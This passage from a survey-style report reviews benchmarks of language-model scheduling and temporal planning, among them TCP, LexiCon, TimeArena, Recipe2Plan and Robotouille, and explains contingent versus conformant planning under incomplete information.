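| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 50.3 | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3 | 78.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1 | 85.6 | 71.4 |
| o4-mini | 76.3 | 86.4 | 81.4 |

GPT-4.1 did hardly better than guessing when it answered directly, but telling it to reason step by step raised its score more than fivefold. On PlanBench, by contrast, a prompt that made GPT-4 write out each state had raised its Blocksworld score by about one point. Qwen3 14B, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, also did better with reasoning. It solved 6% of the TCP problems when it answered directly, 18.5% when told to reason step by step and 56.4% in its reasoning mode. Outputs with correct answers also tended to be longer than those with wrong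 answers.

The conversational style accounts for only a small part of the difficulty. On the bare versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.3% and o4-mini 87.2%, which is 2 to 6 points higher than on the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used fewer reasoning tokens on the conversations, about 6,000 on average compared with 7,400 on the bare versions.

### Parallel tasks and time zones

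Models did best when the three tasks formed a single chain, with B waiting for A and C waiting for B. They did worse when two tasks could overlap, as in the web series problem. In a chain, the order is fixed and the model only has to assign someone to each task. With parallel tasks, the best choice for one task can depend on who does the other, so a model that doesn't revise its division of the work easily misses the fastest schedule.

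Time zones were the other main weakness that Ding and colleagues identified. In one case, Sarah gave her hours in CET, which is one hour ahead of GMT. The model treated CET as two hours ahead, probably because Central Europe is two hours ahead in summer, so it gave a finishing time of 13:00 instead of 14:00.

However, the evidence on time zones is weaker than it looks. When a model failed a problem, the researchers counted an error against every time zone the problem mentioned, even if the model had converted the times correctly. One of their printed examples also seems to have the wrong answer.

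In that example, a one-hour task must come before a two-hour task and another one-hour task, and work may not start before midnight GMT. Sarah, in Australia, works from 22:00 to 06:00 GMT, with lunch from 01:00 to 02:00, and needs three hours between tasks. Ben works from 07:00 to 15:00 GMT. The model answered 08:00, but Ding and colleagues give 14:00 as the correct answer and point out that the model scheduled the first task for 22:00 the evening before, which was too early.

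But 08:00 is possible without starting early. Sarah can do the first task from 00:00 to 01:00 and the two-hour task from 04:00 to 06:00, and Ben can do the last one from 07:00 to 08:00. The answer is 14:00 if Ben does everything alone, so the program may have overlooked the part of Sarah's working day that falls after midnight GMT.

If the program does this generally, some of the errors attributed to models are mistakes in the answer key. Problems in New Zealand's time zone, where models made many more errors than elsewhere, would be especially affected, because a working day there from 9:00 to 17:00 also crosses midnight GMT. Ding and colleagues instead suggest that models make more errors there because the zone is rare in training text. The students' agreement with the key on 50 problems suggests that mistakes in the key are not common. The example also shows that a model can be marked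 correct with an invalid schedule, because TCP checks only the finishing time.

TCP's results date from 2025. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) found TCP to be one of the two most demanding of the nine datasets they compared. They trained and tested only small open models, with at most 12 billion parameters, so their work does not show how the strongest models of 2026 would do on TCP.

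### From five steps to a hundred

Three tasks and six steps are very few for a schedule, so Zhang and colleagues built AsyncPlan-XXL, which has the same kind of problem as AsyncHow but with 5 to 100 actions. A program generates a random network of dependencies, and Gemini 3 Flash writes a description of an activity that fits it. An answer counts as correct only if every action respects its dependencies and the makespan is the shortest possible.

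The first four rows of the table show the percentage of problems that each model solved directly. The last two rows show averages for the same models when they only described the problem in a formal language and a separate program computed the schedule.

| Method | 5 actions | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 98 | 84 | 100 | 90 | 68 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96 | 100 | 94 | 60 | 8 | 0 |
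| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96 | 96 | 68 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94 | 52 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Description in PDDL2.1 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Description for CP-SAT | 93 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 83 |

The four models performed almost equally on problems with five actions and very differently on problems with thirty. Calculating when each action starts is simple, since it starts when the last action it depends on finishes. But a problem with 100 actions has 271 dependencies on average, and one slip along the longest chain makes the answer wrong. Slips like this don't explain every failure. In about 39% of all direct attempts, the answer contained the wrong number of actions, so many models may simply have failed to write out a complete schedule.

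The PDDL2.1 row tests how well models handle durative actions. The models wrote the domain and problem files, and the temporal planner OPTIC then searched for a schedule. They failed mainly because PDDL2.1 spreads a single dependency over several places. To make step 4 wait for step 2, a model has to define a fact such as "step 2 is done" and make it an effect of step 2 and a condition of step 4. The goal must also list every step. Almost all of the files had an incomplete goal, so OPTIC can return a plan that skips some steps.

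The same models were far more accurate with CP-SAT, a general solver for scheduling and similar problems that takes a dependency as one statement about two actions. When the models only listed the actions, durations and dependencies, and an ordinary program turned the list into PDDL2.1, the result was correct for well over half of the problems. The models had therefore mostly understood the descriptions and had trouble with PDDL2.1 notation.

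Some mistakes came from using real-world knowledge to add rules that the description doesn't state. In one five-step problem about baking a chocolate cake, sifting the dry ingredients takes 3 minutes, whisking them takes 5, and mixing in the wet ingredients and baking takes 45, in that order. Preheating the oven takes 15 minutes and must come before greasing the pans, which takes 2. The shortest schedule is 3 + 5 + 45 = 53 minutes. In its PDDL2.1 version, GPT-5-mini also made the baking wait for the hot oven and the greased pans, which gives 15 + 2 + 45 = 62 minutes. That rule makes sense in real baking, but the description doesn't include it, and the answer key counts only the stated rules.

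### Rules about the whole sequence

*LexiCon* has no durations. It takes problems from five planning domains, including Blocksworld, Logistics and Sokoban, and adds five types of rules about the states a plan passes through.

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Always | A fact holds in every state |
| Sometime | A fact holds in at least one state |
| At most once | A fact holds during no more than one unbroken stretch |
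| Sometime before | If one fact ever holds, another has held earlier |
| Sometime after | If one fact ever holds, another holds then or later |

The generator adds rules that make a problem harder without making it impossible. It starts with a problem that has no rules and uses the planner SymK to find an optimal plan. It then looks for a rule that this plan breaks, and rejects any rule that contradicts the others or already follows from them.

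In one example, a robot has to reach a red ball in a set of rooms with locked doors. The shortest plan takes four actions and goes through a green door, so the generator can add a rule that the green door always stays locked. Two more rules require the robot to be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box to be in room 3 then or later. The robot starts in room 1, so it meets the first requirement from the start and must then move the box. With these rules, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

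A compiler rewrites the rules as ordinary facts, conditions and goals, so that SymK can find the new optimal plan as it would for a problem without rules. For the rule "be in room 1 at some point", for example, a new fact can record that the visit has happened, and the goal can include that fact. A program also checks each model's plan by simulating it on the rewritten problem and comparing its length with the optimal length.

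The three model plans printed for the robot problem are all invalid. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to drop the box while facing a door, and DeepSeek R1 never moved the box. Only R1 ignored a rule, while the other two models broke local constraints that would apply even without any rules.

The benchmark has 30 problems for each combination of domain and number of rules. In Blocksworld, o3 found an optimal plan for 76% of the problems with one rule, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. The scores for three and five rules differ by only one problem. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, also did worse as the number of rules grew. With ten rules, most models failed to find any valid plan for most problems, and models without a reasoning mode found no optimal plans with more than one rule.

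It is hard to tell how much of this fall comes from the rules themselves. Each rule is meant to exclude the shortest plan, so problems with more rules also need longer plans, and earlier tests had shown that models fail more often on long plans. The way plans were extracted may also have lowered some models' scores. If an action did not match the required format, the program replaced it with the most similar valid action, which could be the wrong one. This affected 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plans for Sokoban with ten rules, but almost none of o3's.

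DeepSeek R1 was the only model whose written reasoning LexiCon could examine closely. The model set subgoals, backtracked and compared alternatives, but it usually built one valid plan and then tried to shorten it, which does not guarantee an optimal plan.

### One reading, one answer

*SCHEDBench* (2026) covers types of scheduling that TCP and Natural Plan leave out, such as jobs competing for the same machine and penalties for missing a preference. LexiCon's tasks don't involve clock time, and AsyncHow doesn't limit the number of helpers.

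In the tests of direct planning, however, the model always reads the whole problem once and answers once. It does not carry out the first step and see what happens, and it cannot ask questions. The LexiCon group plans to add problems in which the model sees only part of the situation.

TCP comes closest to showing where the facts in a schedule come from. In its bare dialogues, one person asks how the project is divided up, and the other lists the tasks. They then state how long each task takes and which tasks have to wait for others, and each volunteers their working hours, lunch breaks and days off. Someone organising a real project would have to hold that conversation, and might forget to ask for a fact they need, such as when people take lunch. In TCP, the model reads a transcript that already contains everything the schedule depends on.

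## Can language models run overlapping tasks in a simulation?

Some benchmarks have a language model run a simulated kitchen or laboratory instead of asking it for a schedule in one reply. The model chooses an action, a program simulates the result and reports it, and the model chooses again. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. In 2024, agents were slow and often failed when several tasks overlapped. Agents built on newer models do much better.

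The messages contain facts that were missing at the start, but the agent seldom has to look for them. If it tries to use a busy oven, it gets an error message whether or not it had considered that the oven might be busy. Information gathering would mean checking whether the oven is free before trying to use it, because the plan depends on the answer.

### Tea and laundry in TimeArena

*TimeArena* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is a text simulation with 30 tasks, ten each from cooking, housework and laboratory work. The agent gets one, two or three tasks at once and has to finish them in as few simulated minutes as possible. Some actions, such as washing a teapot, occupy the agent until they end, while others, such as boiling water, leave it free to do something else. An object in use can't be used for another action.

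One of the paper's examples combines three household tasks.

| Task | Action | Minutes | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | boil water | 8 | |
| | wash teapot | 4 | |
| | wash cup | 5 | |
| | make tea | 3 | boiled water, clean teapot |
| | pour tea | 2 | tea, clean cup |
| Wash clothes | machine wash | 20 | free machine |
| | hang up | 5 | washed clothes |
| Wash bed sheet | machine wash | 15 | free machine |
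| | hang up | 3 | washed sheet |

The agent puts the water on to boil in minute 1 and starts washing the clothes in minute 2. In minute 3 it tries to wash the sheet and gets a message that the machine is busy. In minute 4 it tries to make tea and gets a message that the teapot is dirty and the water has not boiled. It washes the teapot from minute 5 to minute 8. By then the water has boiled, so the agent can make the tea.

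No schedule can finish these tasks in less than 38 minutes, because the two loads need the machine for 35 minutes and hanging up the last one takes at least 3 more. Boiling the water first delayed the finish by a minute. The two rejected actions did not delay it further, because the agent's own work adds up to only 22 minutes.

The starting prompt describes each task and lists the valid actions, the objects and their initial states, such as a dirty cup. It explains that some actions run by themselves but gives only examples. It leaves out the durations, and the agent has to work out the dependencies from the descriptions. It learns how long an action takes only after starting it. In one sample message, washing a cup takes nine minutes, which would be hard to guess. The agent has no way to ask for a duration in advance, so it cannot find out whether the clothes or the sheet should go first.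 (Washing the sheet first would take at least 40 minutes in all.)

### How far GPT-4 fell behind

An action that takes tᵢ minutes earns this share of the progress score:

sᵢ = tᵢ / Σ tⱼ × 100%

The durations in the example add up to 65 minutes, so making the tea is worth 4.6% of the score, and an agent that only loaded the machine twice could get 54%. The completion rate is more informative because it counts only combinations that the agent finishes. A run fails after 40 minutes per task or after five wrong actions in a row.

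The table shows GPT-4's completion rate on ten combinations per cell. It also shows GPT-4's average time in minutes on the combinations it finished and, in brackets, the average time of a reference schedule.

| Tasks at once | Cooking | Household | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 28.2 (18.9) | 100%, 17.2 (12.8) | 90%, 18.7 (16.1) |
| 2 | 70%, 52.6 (35.0) | 100%, 34.5 (23.6) | 50%, 39.2 (24.6) |
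| 3 | 40%, 76.3 (52.5) | 90%, 54.8 (35.4) | 60%, 60.3 (35.5) |

The six weaker models almost never finished two or three tasks. Several got stuck alternating between a wrong action and waiting, which kept them within the five-in-a-row rule.

The abstract states that GPT-4 lags behind humans, but the paper reports no trial with people. The reference schedule comes from a program that has every duration and starts the actions that run by themselves as early as possible. Some of GPT-4's delay is therefore due to not having the durations, but some was avoidable. Waiting made up more than half of the models' valid actions, and most of the waits were unnecessary. In one printed log, the agent starts the rice, which cooks by itself for four minutes, and then waits although it has not yet fetched the beef.

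Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 estimate the durations and dependencies and plan everything before its first action. Its completion rate fell from 90% to 60% for three household tasks, and from 40% to zero for three cooking tasks. The researchers think the drop was partly due to wrong estimates and to GPT-4 following its plan too rigidly.

*ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people in a different kitchen simulation, where the model writes the whole plan in advance for one to three cooks. People completed every order and were faster than GPT-5, which completed 65%. When the researchers removed the kitchen and left only the allocation and timing of the work, the best models came within 1–7% of the shortest possible time. GPT-5 could evidently schedule the work, and most of its shortfall came from also having to handle locations, plates and workstations.

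### When hurrying ruins the dish

Nothing in TimeArena burns or goes cold, so an agent can safely start every self-running action as early as possible. *Haste Makes Waste* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Recipe2Plan, a benchmark of 65 pairs of real recipes where starting early can be a mistake, because some steps must begin within a few minutes of the previous step.

One pair includes vada, a deep-fried lentil snack. Preparing the paste (blending, slicing, mixing and shaping) takes 24 minutes of the cook's own work. Heating the oil takes 5 minutes and needs no attention, but frying must start within 5 minutes of the oil being hot. GPT-4o heated the oil first, so it was hot at minute 5 and frying had to begin by minute 10, but the paste could not be ready before minute 24. To fry at minute 24, the cook would have to start heating the oil between minutes 14 and 19.

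Recipe2Plan's difference constraints include maximum gaps between actions as well as the usual minimum gaps, so an action can start too early or too late.

The recipes state how long each step takes, which steps the cook may interrupt and all the time limits. The agent has to infer which steps depend on others, which run by themselves and which need the same oven, microwave or stove. Wu's group measured how well three annotators agreed and chose to state interruptions and time limits because the annotators agreed least about those. After each action, the agent receives either the current time and the state of the equipment or an explanation of the rule it broke. Breaking a time limit ends the run.

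To measure speed, Wu and colleagues divide the minutes an agent saves by overlapping steps by the total length of the self-running steps it has completed:

efficiency = T_saved / T_auto

They then divide this by the efficiency of a reference plan at the same point. The table gives GPT-4o's results in percent.

| Condition | Pairs completed | Steps completed | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
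| No time limits | 90.8 | 99.1 | 78.2 |
| Time limits | 21.5 | 64.0 | 109.5 |
| Time limits, unstated facts supplied | 27.7 | 60.6 | 116.0 |
| The same, one recipe at a time | 49.2 | 85.7 | not given |

With time limits, GPT-4o overlapped more work than the reference plan and ruined most of the meals. (A score above 100% is possible because the reference plan comes from a heuristic that may not find the best schedule.) Telling it to ignore speed and cook one recipe after the other nearly doubled its success rate. It still failed half of the recipe pairs, so trying to save time was not the only cause of its failures.

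Supplying the dependencies, the self-running steps and the equipment needs raised the number of completed pairs only from 14 to 18, so missing facts weren't the main problem either. GPT-4o had already inferred most of these facts correctly.

Error messages made far more difference. Without time limits, GPT-4o completed 59 of the 65 pairs when it acted step by step but only two when it wrote the whole plan in advance. An agent that tries to bake before the oven is hot can read the error message, wait and try again. It can't retry after leaving the oil on for too long, which probably explains much of the fall from 90.8% to 21.5% when time limits were added.

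The benchmark does not require the agent to find anything. Wu's group mentions searching a kitchen for ingredients as something to add later.

### Robotouille's two sets of tasks

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) presents a cooking simulator whose rules follow the PDDL pattern of preconditions and effects. Cooking actions also have delayed effects, so food becomes cooked some steps after the action. The agent gets the rules and the goal at the start. At every step it also gets a full description of the kitchen and a list of all valid actions, so the problem is fully observable. The only new information it gets from acting is what its actions did.

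The simulator has two sets of ten single-agent tasks, with ten kitchens for each task. In the synchronous set, the agent assembles sandwiches and burgers with precooked meat. In the asynchronous set, the meat is raw, and some tasks add fried food or soup, so the agent can chop vegetables while a pot boils. An attempt succeeds if it reaches the goal within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

GPT-4o solved 47% of the synchronous problems and 11% of the asynchronous ones using ReAct, a method in which the model writes some reasoning and one action, then reads the new state before continuing. When it wrote whole plans in advance, it solved at most 14% of the synchronous problems and 1% of the asynchronous ones.

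The gap between 47% and 11% overstates the effect of the delays, because the asynchronous tasks also tend to be longer and involve more equipment. The researchers therefore set the cooking time to zero in three asynchronous tasks. GPT-4o then solved 16 of 30 problems, compared with 9 of 30 with the delays. The delays seem to make the tasks harder, although 30 attempts per condition is a small sample. In the other seven asynchronous tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in only 2 of 70 attempts.

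In the synchronous set, 64% of failures came from misunderstanding the goal, for example by leaving an ingredient uncut, and 32% came from breaking a rule. In the asynchronous set, 57% came from breaking a rule and 34% from misunderstanding the goal. Most of the rule-breaking involved the requirement that a station hold a single item before the agent can use it. GPT-4o kept trying to cut several onions at once, as a real cook can. The asynchronous tasks use stoves, fryers and sinks as well as cutting boards, so the agent has more opportunities to break this rule.

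GPT-4o also had trouble recovering. In a version that repeated the rules before every action, it needed a stove for some chicken, but all the stoves were occupied. It took a piece of bread off one, noticed that its hands were now full, and put the bread back on the same stove. It repeated this until it ran out of steps. The agent's prompt contained only its most recent reasoning and action, which saved money but may have made such loops more likely.

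Another experiment resembles PlanBench's replanning test, except that the model isn't explicitly told about the unexpected change. In six synchronous tasks, a cut ingredient could turn back into an uncut one, once per run. Going by the per-task results, GPT-4o's successes fell from 28 of 60 to 5 of 60. The description GPT-4o received at the next step included the new state, so it only had to read the description and cut the ingredient again.

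### Newer models in the same kitchen

Of the three simulations, only Robotouille has a good range of later results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with ReAct. The middle three rows come from *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026), and the last row comes from *HaReCAP* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

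| Model | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22 | 6 |

The rows may not be strictly comparable, because studies that use Robotouille set different step limits. The original test allowed 1.5 times the minimum number of steps, whereas *ReCAP* (2025) allowed four times the minimum. Extra steps help most when an agent wastes time but eventually recovers. Even so, every model in the table did worse on the asynchronous set.

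The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The ReCAP method, which splits the goal into subtasks and shows the model the remaining plan again after each one, raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22% to 75% on the synchronous set and from 6% to 46% on the asynchronous set. Li's group gave the agent the result of every possible next action, computed from the simulator's rules, and warned it when it returned to an earlier state. This raised Qwen3 235B from 31% to 72% on the asynchronous set, and adding examples from 50 earlier successful runs raised it to 82%. The agent had less state to track with this help, which suggests that tracking state was much of the difficulty.

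None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash already scored close to the maximum on the synchronous set, so stronger models probably have little room to improve there.

### Clocks that keep running

In TimeArena and Recipe2Plan, simulated time does not advance while the model thinks. *ARE* (2025) describes a platform for testing agents, where time-sensitive tasks also count thinking time. Models scored higher in a mode that ignored thinking time, and the difference was much larger for reasoning models. Long reasoning can improve a plan but still make the agent act too late.

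Other recent tests deal with results that arrive late. In *AsyncTool* (2026), agents work on several tasks while waiting for replies from software tools, and they struggle to keep track of each task's progress. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks in which a main agent hands work to subagents and keeps working while they run. All nine did worse when results arrived at different times, completing 26.0% of the tasks on average, compared with 29.7% when results arrived in batches.

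Repairing a plan can work better than starting again. Zhang and colleagues, who made AsyncPlan-XXL, had models describe a scheduling problem to a solver, then changed the tasks during execution. Accuracy was 46.1% at first and rose to 84.5% when the models updated only the constraints affected by the change.

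## Why do these benchmarks state every fact at the start?

Zhang and colleagues, who made the travel and shopping benchmark DeepPlanning, criticise classical and temporal planning tests because they "abstract away the complex information acquisition process inherent to reality". Someone planning a real trip has to find out which flights have seats and whether a museum is open on the day of the visit. An assistant buying clothes may have to look up the customer's size. A classical or temporal test would put all of this in the prompt.

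Planning researchers made the same complaint before they had language models to test. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* mentions that people often call classical planning unrealistic because it assumes complete information. The assumption is also common outside planning. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) observe in *QuestBench* that most work on mathematical and logical reasoning has used tasks that contain everything needed to solve them.

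The criticism applies to some benchmarks more than others. The table distinguishes between what a model has to derive from the first prompt and what it can learn only by acting.

| Benchmark | In the first prompt | To derive from the prompt | To learn by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | rules for every action, all true facts, goal | the state after each action | nothing |
| TCP | task durations and order, breaks, working hours | hours in a common time zone, division of the work | nothing |
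| *LexiCon* | rules for every action, all true facts, goal, extra constraints | the state after each action, whether the whole plan obeys the constraints | nothing |
| TimeArena | tasks, valid actions, objects and their initial states | which actions must wait for others | how long each action takes |

Only TimeArena holds back facts that the best schedule depends on. Even there, agents learn the durations without having to look for them.

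### Reasons for stating everything

One reason is PDDL's closed-world assumption, which treats every unstated fact as false. Huang, Cao and colleagues write in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) that this makes uncertain beliefs difficult to represent. If the person writing the four-block problem did not know whether yellow was on orange or on the table and left out the facts that depend on this, a planner would treat yellow as nowhere and orange as covered. It would report that the problem has no solution, although it can be solved in either case.

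Extensions of the formalism can express uncertainty, but Valmeekam and colleagues chose the classical version for PlanBench because they wanted to start with "the most fundamental planning formalism".

Complete facts also make answers easy to check. When facts are missing, a plan is sure to work only if it works in every state that the known facts allow. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) defines a correct plan this way, as one that solves a separate classical problem for each possible initial state. Ten independent yes-or-no unknowns give 1,024 problems to check, and thirty give more than a billion. A benchmark can avoid checking them all by running the model in a simulation with one hidden state, but then a lucky guess passes. If yellow is equally likely to be in either place, a model that assumes it is on the table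 will be right half the time.

Researchers can also compare a model's plan with a planner's. *LexiCon* does this with SymK's plans, and Corrêa and colleagues had to give models and planners the same files to show that the models had caught up. The comparison is less fair when facts are missing. The shortest plan for the four blocks takes four steps if yellow is on orange and two if it is on the table. A model that has to look first would seem slower than a planner that was given yellow's position. Planners for incomplete information exist, but Huang and colleagues note that these need complete planning models written by hand.

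The last reason, which *NATURAL PLAN* gives explicitly, is to test planning separately from other skills. Its prompts contain data that the researchers had collected with Google Flights, Google Maps and Google Calendar. In one meeting problem, a visitor arrives in San Francisco's Marina District at 9:00 and wants to see a friend who will be at Alamo Square from 15:45 to 20:00. The prompt also gives the travel time, 15 minutes. The researchers wanted to keep tool use out of the test and expected this to make evaluation much simpler.

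Suppose an agent must find the facts and then plan with them:

P(success) = P(finds the facts) × P(plans correctly, given the facts)

A success rate of 36% could come from 60% on each part, or from 40% on the first and 90% on the second, so the overall score does not show which part needs work.

Benchmark designers also try to exclude knowledge of the world. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* points out that standard planners also require somebody to have already worked out which actions exist and what they do. Ding and colleagues gave TCP invented tasks so that models could not recall the answers from their training text. Nobody can look up the working hours of an invented person, so the designers had to put them in the prompt or build a simulated world that contained them.

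### How well the reasons hold up

A benchmark can hide facts from the agent and still check its answers automatically, as DeepPlanning does. Each of its tasks runs on an offline database that the agent can query only through a fixed set of tools. The designers adjusted the data until each task had exactly one best solution, and ordinary code scores the result. This takes a lot of construction work. A travel task has 7,708 database records on average, and a language model has to convert each itinerary into a format that the scoring code can read.

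Testing planning separately is a better reason, especially for the years when models failed at small Blocksworld problems even when given every fact. Researchers would have learned little about those failures by adding a search for facts. The reason is weaker for the strongest models of 2026, which solve much larger problems. Researchers can also test planning and information gathering separately by posing the same problem with and without the facts. Huang and colleagues did this with a set of floor plans, using the version that includes all the connections between rooms as the control.

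A prompt that lists the needed facts saves the model from searching for them and also shows it which facts are needed. In the San Francisco problem, the only journey time in the prompt is the one the visitor needs, while someone using a map service has to decide which journey to look up. The model also never has to identify missing information or determine when it has enough. A model that always treated its information as complete would lose no points for doing so on PlanBench. Corrêa and colleagues list handling incomplete specifications as a strength that language models could bring to a partnership with planners, but all 360 of their problems are completely specified.

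### One block out of sight

A small change to the four-block problem shows what benchmarks leave out by stating every fact at the start. As before, red is on blue, blue and orange are on the table, the hand is empty, and the goal is to have orange on red. This time, the planner knows only that yellow is either on orange or on the table, not which.

| | Yellow on orange | Yellow on the table |
|---|---|---|
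| Shortest plan | unstack yellow from orange, put down yellow, pick up orange, stack orange on red | pick up orange, stack orange on red |
| Steps | 4 | 2 |

No fixed sequence of actions works in both cases. If yellow is on orange, the hand has to lift yellow before it can pick up orange. The action for that is "unstack yellow from orange", which is impossible if yellow is on the table. Lifting yellow from the table requires "pick up yellow", which is impossible if yellow is on orange. A sequence that can be carried out in both cases therefore never moves yellow, so it fails if yellow is on orange.

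One look solves the problem:

```
look whether yellow is on orange
if it is: unstack yellow from orange, put down yellow
pick up orange
stack orange on red
```

After the look, this plan takes four steps in one case and two in the other.

In planning terminology, the belief state is the set of states that are possible given what the planner knows. In this example, it contains two states. A sensing action, such as the look, reveals a fact without changing the world. A contingent (or conditional) plan branches on what the sensing actions reveal, while a conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that must work from every possible initial state without sensing. The example has a contingent plan but no conformant one.

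*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a study of planning for a lunar rover, writes a contingent planning problem as a tuple:

Π = ⟨P, A_act, A_sense, φ_I, G⟩

P is the set of facts and G is the goal. A_act is the set of actions that change the world, and A_sense is the set of actions that sense it. The formula φ_I replaces the single initial state of a classical problem with a description of all the possible initial states. For the blocks, it would list the six certain facts and add "either yellow is on orange, or yellow is on the table and orange is clear".

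According to *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023), an action is applicable in a belief state only if its preconditions hold in every state in the set. This rules out lifting yellow before the look. *Temporal Planning with Incomplete Knowledge and Perceptual Information* (2022) describes how sensing a fact f splits a belief state B in two:

B⁺ = {s ∈ B : f is true in s}

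B⁻ = {s ∈ B : f is false in s}

Looking whether yellow is on orange leaves one state in each part, so the rest of the problem is classical in both branches.

### When a blind plan is enough

Whether a planner needs to observe the state depends on what happens when it attempts an action whose preconditions are false. PDDL forbids such an action, but some formalisms let an agent attempt any action at any time. If a failed attempt does nothing, a conformant plan exists for the four blocks: unstack yellow from orange, put down yellow, pick up orange, stack orange on red. If yellow was already on the table, the first two actions have no effect and the last two reach the goal.

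Looking may still be worthwhile. Suppose the look costs as much as c steps and the probability that yellow is on orange is p. The blind plan always takes four steps, while the branching plan takes this many on average:

c + 4p + 2(1 − p) = c + 2 + 2p

If a look takes c steps and yellow is on orange with probability p, looking is better on average when c < 2(1 − p). A one-step look is therefore worthwhile when yellow is probably on the table, but not when it is probably on orange. This choice never arises in a benchmark with complete information.

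The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives another example. A security robot has to make sure a window is locked. It knows the window is not open, but not whether it is locked or closed but unlocked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so the survey concludes that no fixed sequence of actions works and the robot has to check first.

This is true if the robot can push the window only when it is unlocked. If pushing a locked window does nothing, the robot can always succeed without checking the window by pushing up, flipping the lock, pushing down and flipping the lock again. If the window starts closed but unlocked, it opens, stays open during the first flip (which has no effect on an open window), closes and then locks. If it starts locked, it does not move, then unlocks, stays closed and locks again.

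Palacios and Geffner showed how to compute such plans with a classical planner, which partly answers the criticism of classical tests. Their program rewrites an uncertain problem as a classical one whose facts describe what is known. For the blocks, it would track the facts separately under two assumptions, that yellow started on orange and that it started on the table. After the first two blind actions, orange is clear and the hand is empty under both. One of the assumptions must be true, so an extra "merge" action can add the fact that orange is certainly clear, and the planner can continue.

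T0, a planner based on this method, was the best planner in the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. The rewritten problem can grow exponentially with a measure of how many uncertainties interact, but that measure is small in most of the benchmark problems examined.

Skill at classical planning is therefore useful under uncertainty too. But the rewriting starts from a complete list of possible initial states, so someone must already have noticed that yellow's position was unknown and worked out where it could be.

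### How much harder planning becomes

Researchers measure the difficulty of a kind of planning by the time or memory needed, in the worst case, to decide whether a plan exists. The table gives the results that Rintanen (2004) collected and completed in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* for problems with several possible initial states. PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size n, EXP problems in exponential time, EXPSPACE problems with exponential memory, and 2-EXP problems in doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Each class contains the ones before it.

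| What the planner can observe | Actions with certain outcomes | Actions with uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some facts | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Classical planning, with one known initial state and deterministic actions, is in PSPACE. The hidden-block problem belongs to the EXPSPACE class in the bottom row. *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling* (Rintanen, 2016) places temporal planning in the same class, but there the difficulty comes from having to keep track of a possibly very long agenda of future events.

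Hidden facts make planning harder because the planner has to search through sets of states, called belief states, instead of single states. With n facts there can be 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ belief states. The ordinary four-block problem has 125 states that can occur, so it has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible belief states.

When actions have certain outcomes, planning is in the same complexity class whether the planner can observe some facts or none. An observation only divides the initial set of possible states among the plan's branches, so the belief states in different branches never contain more states in total than the planner started with. Actions with uncertain outcomes can keep adding possible states.

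If a plan only has to succeed with some probability below 1, say 90%, and the planner can observe only some facts or none, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a plan exists.

These are worst cases, but Rintanen explains that many real planning and scheduling problems are manageable because their plans are short and good rules of thumb exist. The hidden-block problem has only two states in its belief state. However, an agent cannot avoid the worst case by choosing one action at a time, because to be sure that its first action is safe, it has to establish that a complete plan can follow.

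### What a planner may not know

Yellow's position is a hidden state. The planner knows every rule and every possible arrangement, and only has to find out which arrangement is real. Belief states are best at describing this kind of uncertainty, though contingent planning makes it look easier to resolve than it often is. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* lists four assumptions that fail on the Moon. The description of possible initial states may be wrong because records go out of date. Grasps also fail, readings take time, and a damaged connector cannot be repaired.

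The planner has to consider a range of values for an unknown duration or price. The value usually affects whether a plan meets a deadline or budget, not which steps are possible, and sometimes the planner doesn't need to find it out. In the three-task project with two workers, task C has an hour of slack, so the planner doesn't need to ask whether it will take 2 hours or 3. Asking about task B is worthwhile if the deadline is 5 hours, because B has no slack.

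An unstated preference, such as whether a traveller would rather save money or time, exists only in that person's head. Li and colleagues explain that tests of such cases are hard to score because there is no single right question to ask. They distinguish these subjective cases from underspecified problems, where the missing fact is clear and one question can supply it. For example, a problem might ask how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, without giving the original number. They also set aside ambiguous requests, where each reading has its own answer. "Put orange on the red block" would be ambiguous if there were two red blocks.

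Benchmark designers tend to avoid unstated preferences. In TCP, the goal is always the earliest finish. DeepPlanning includes the customer's wishes in the request but leaves facts such as clothing size for the agent to look up.

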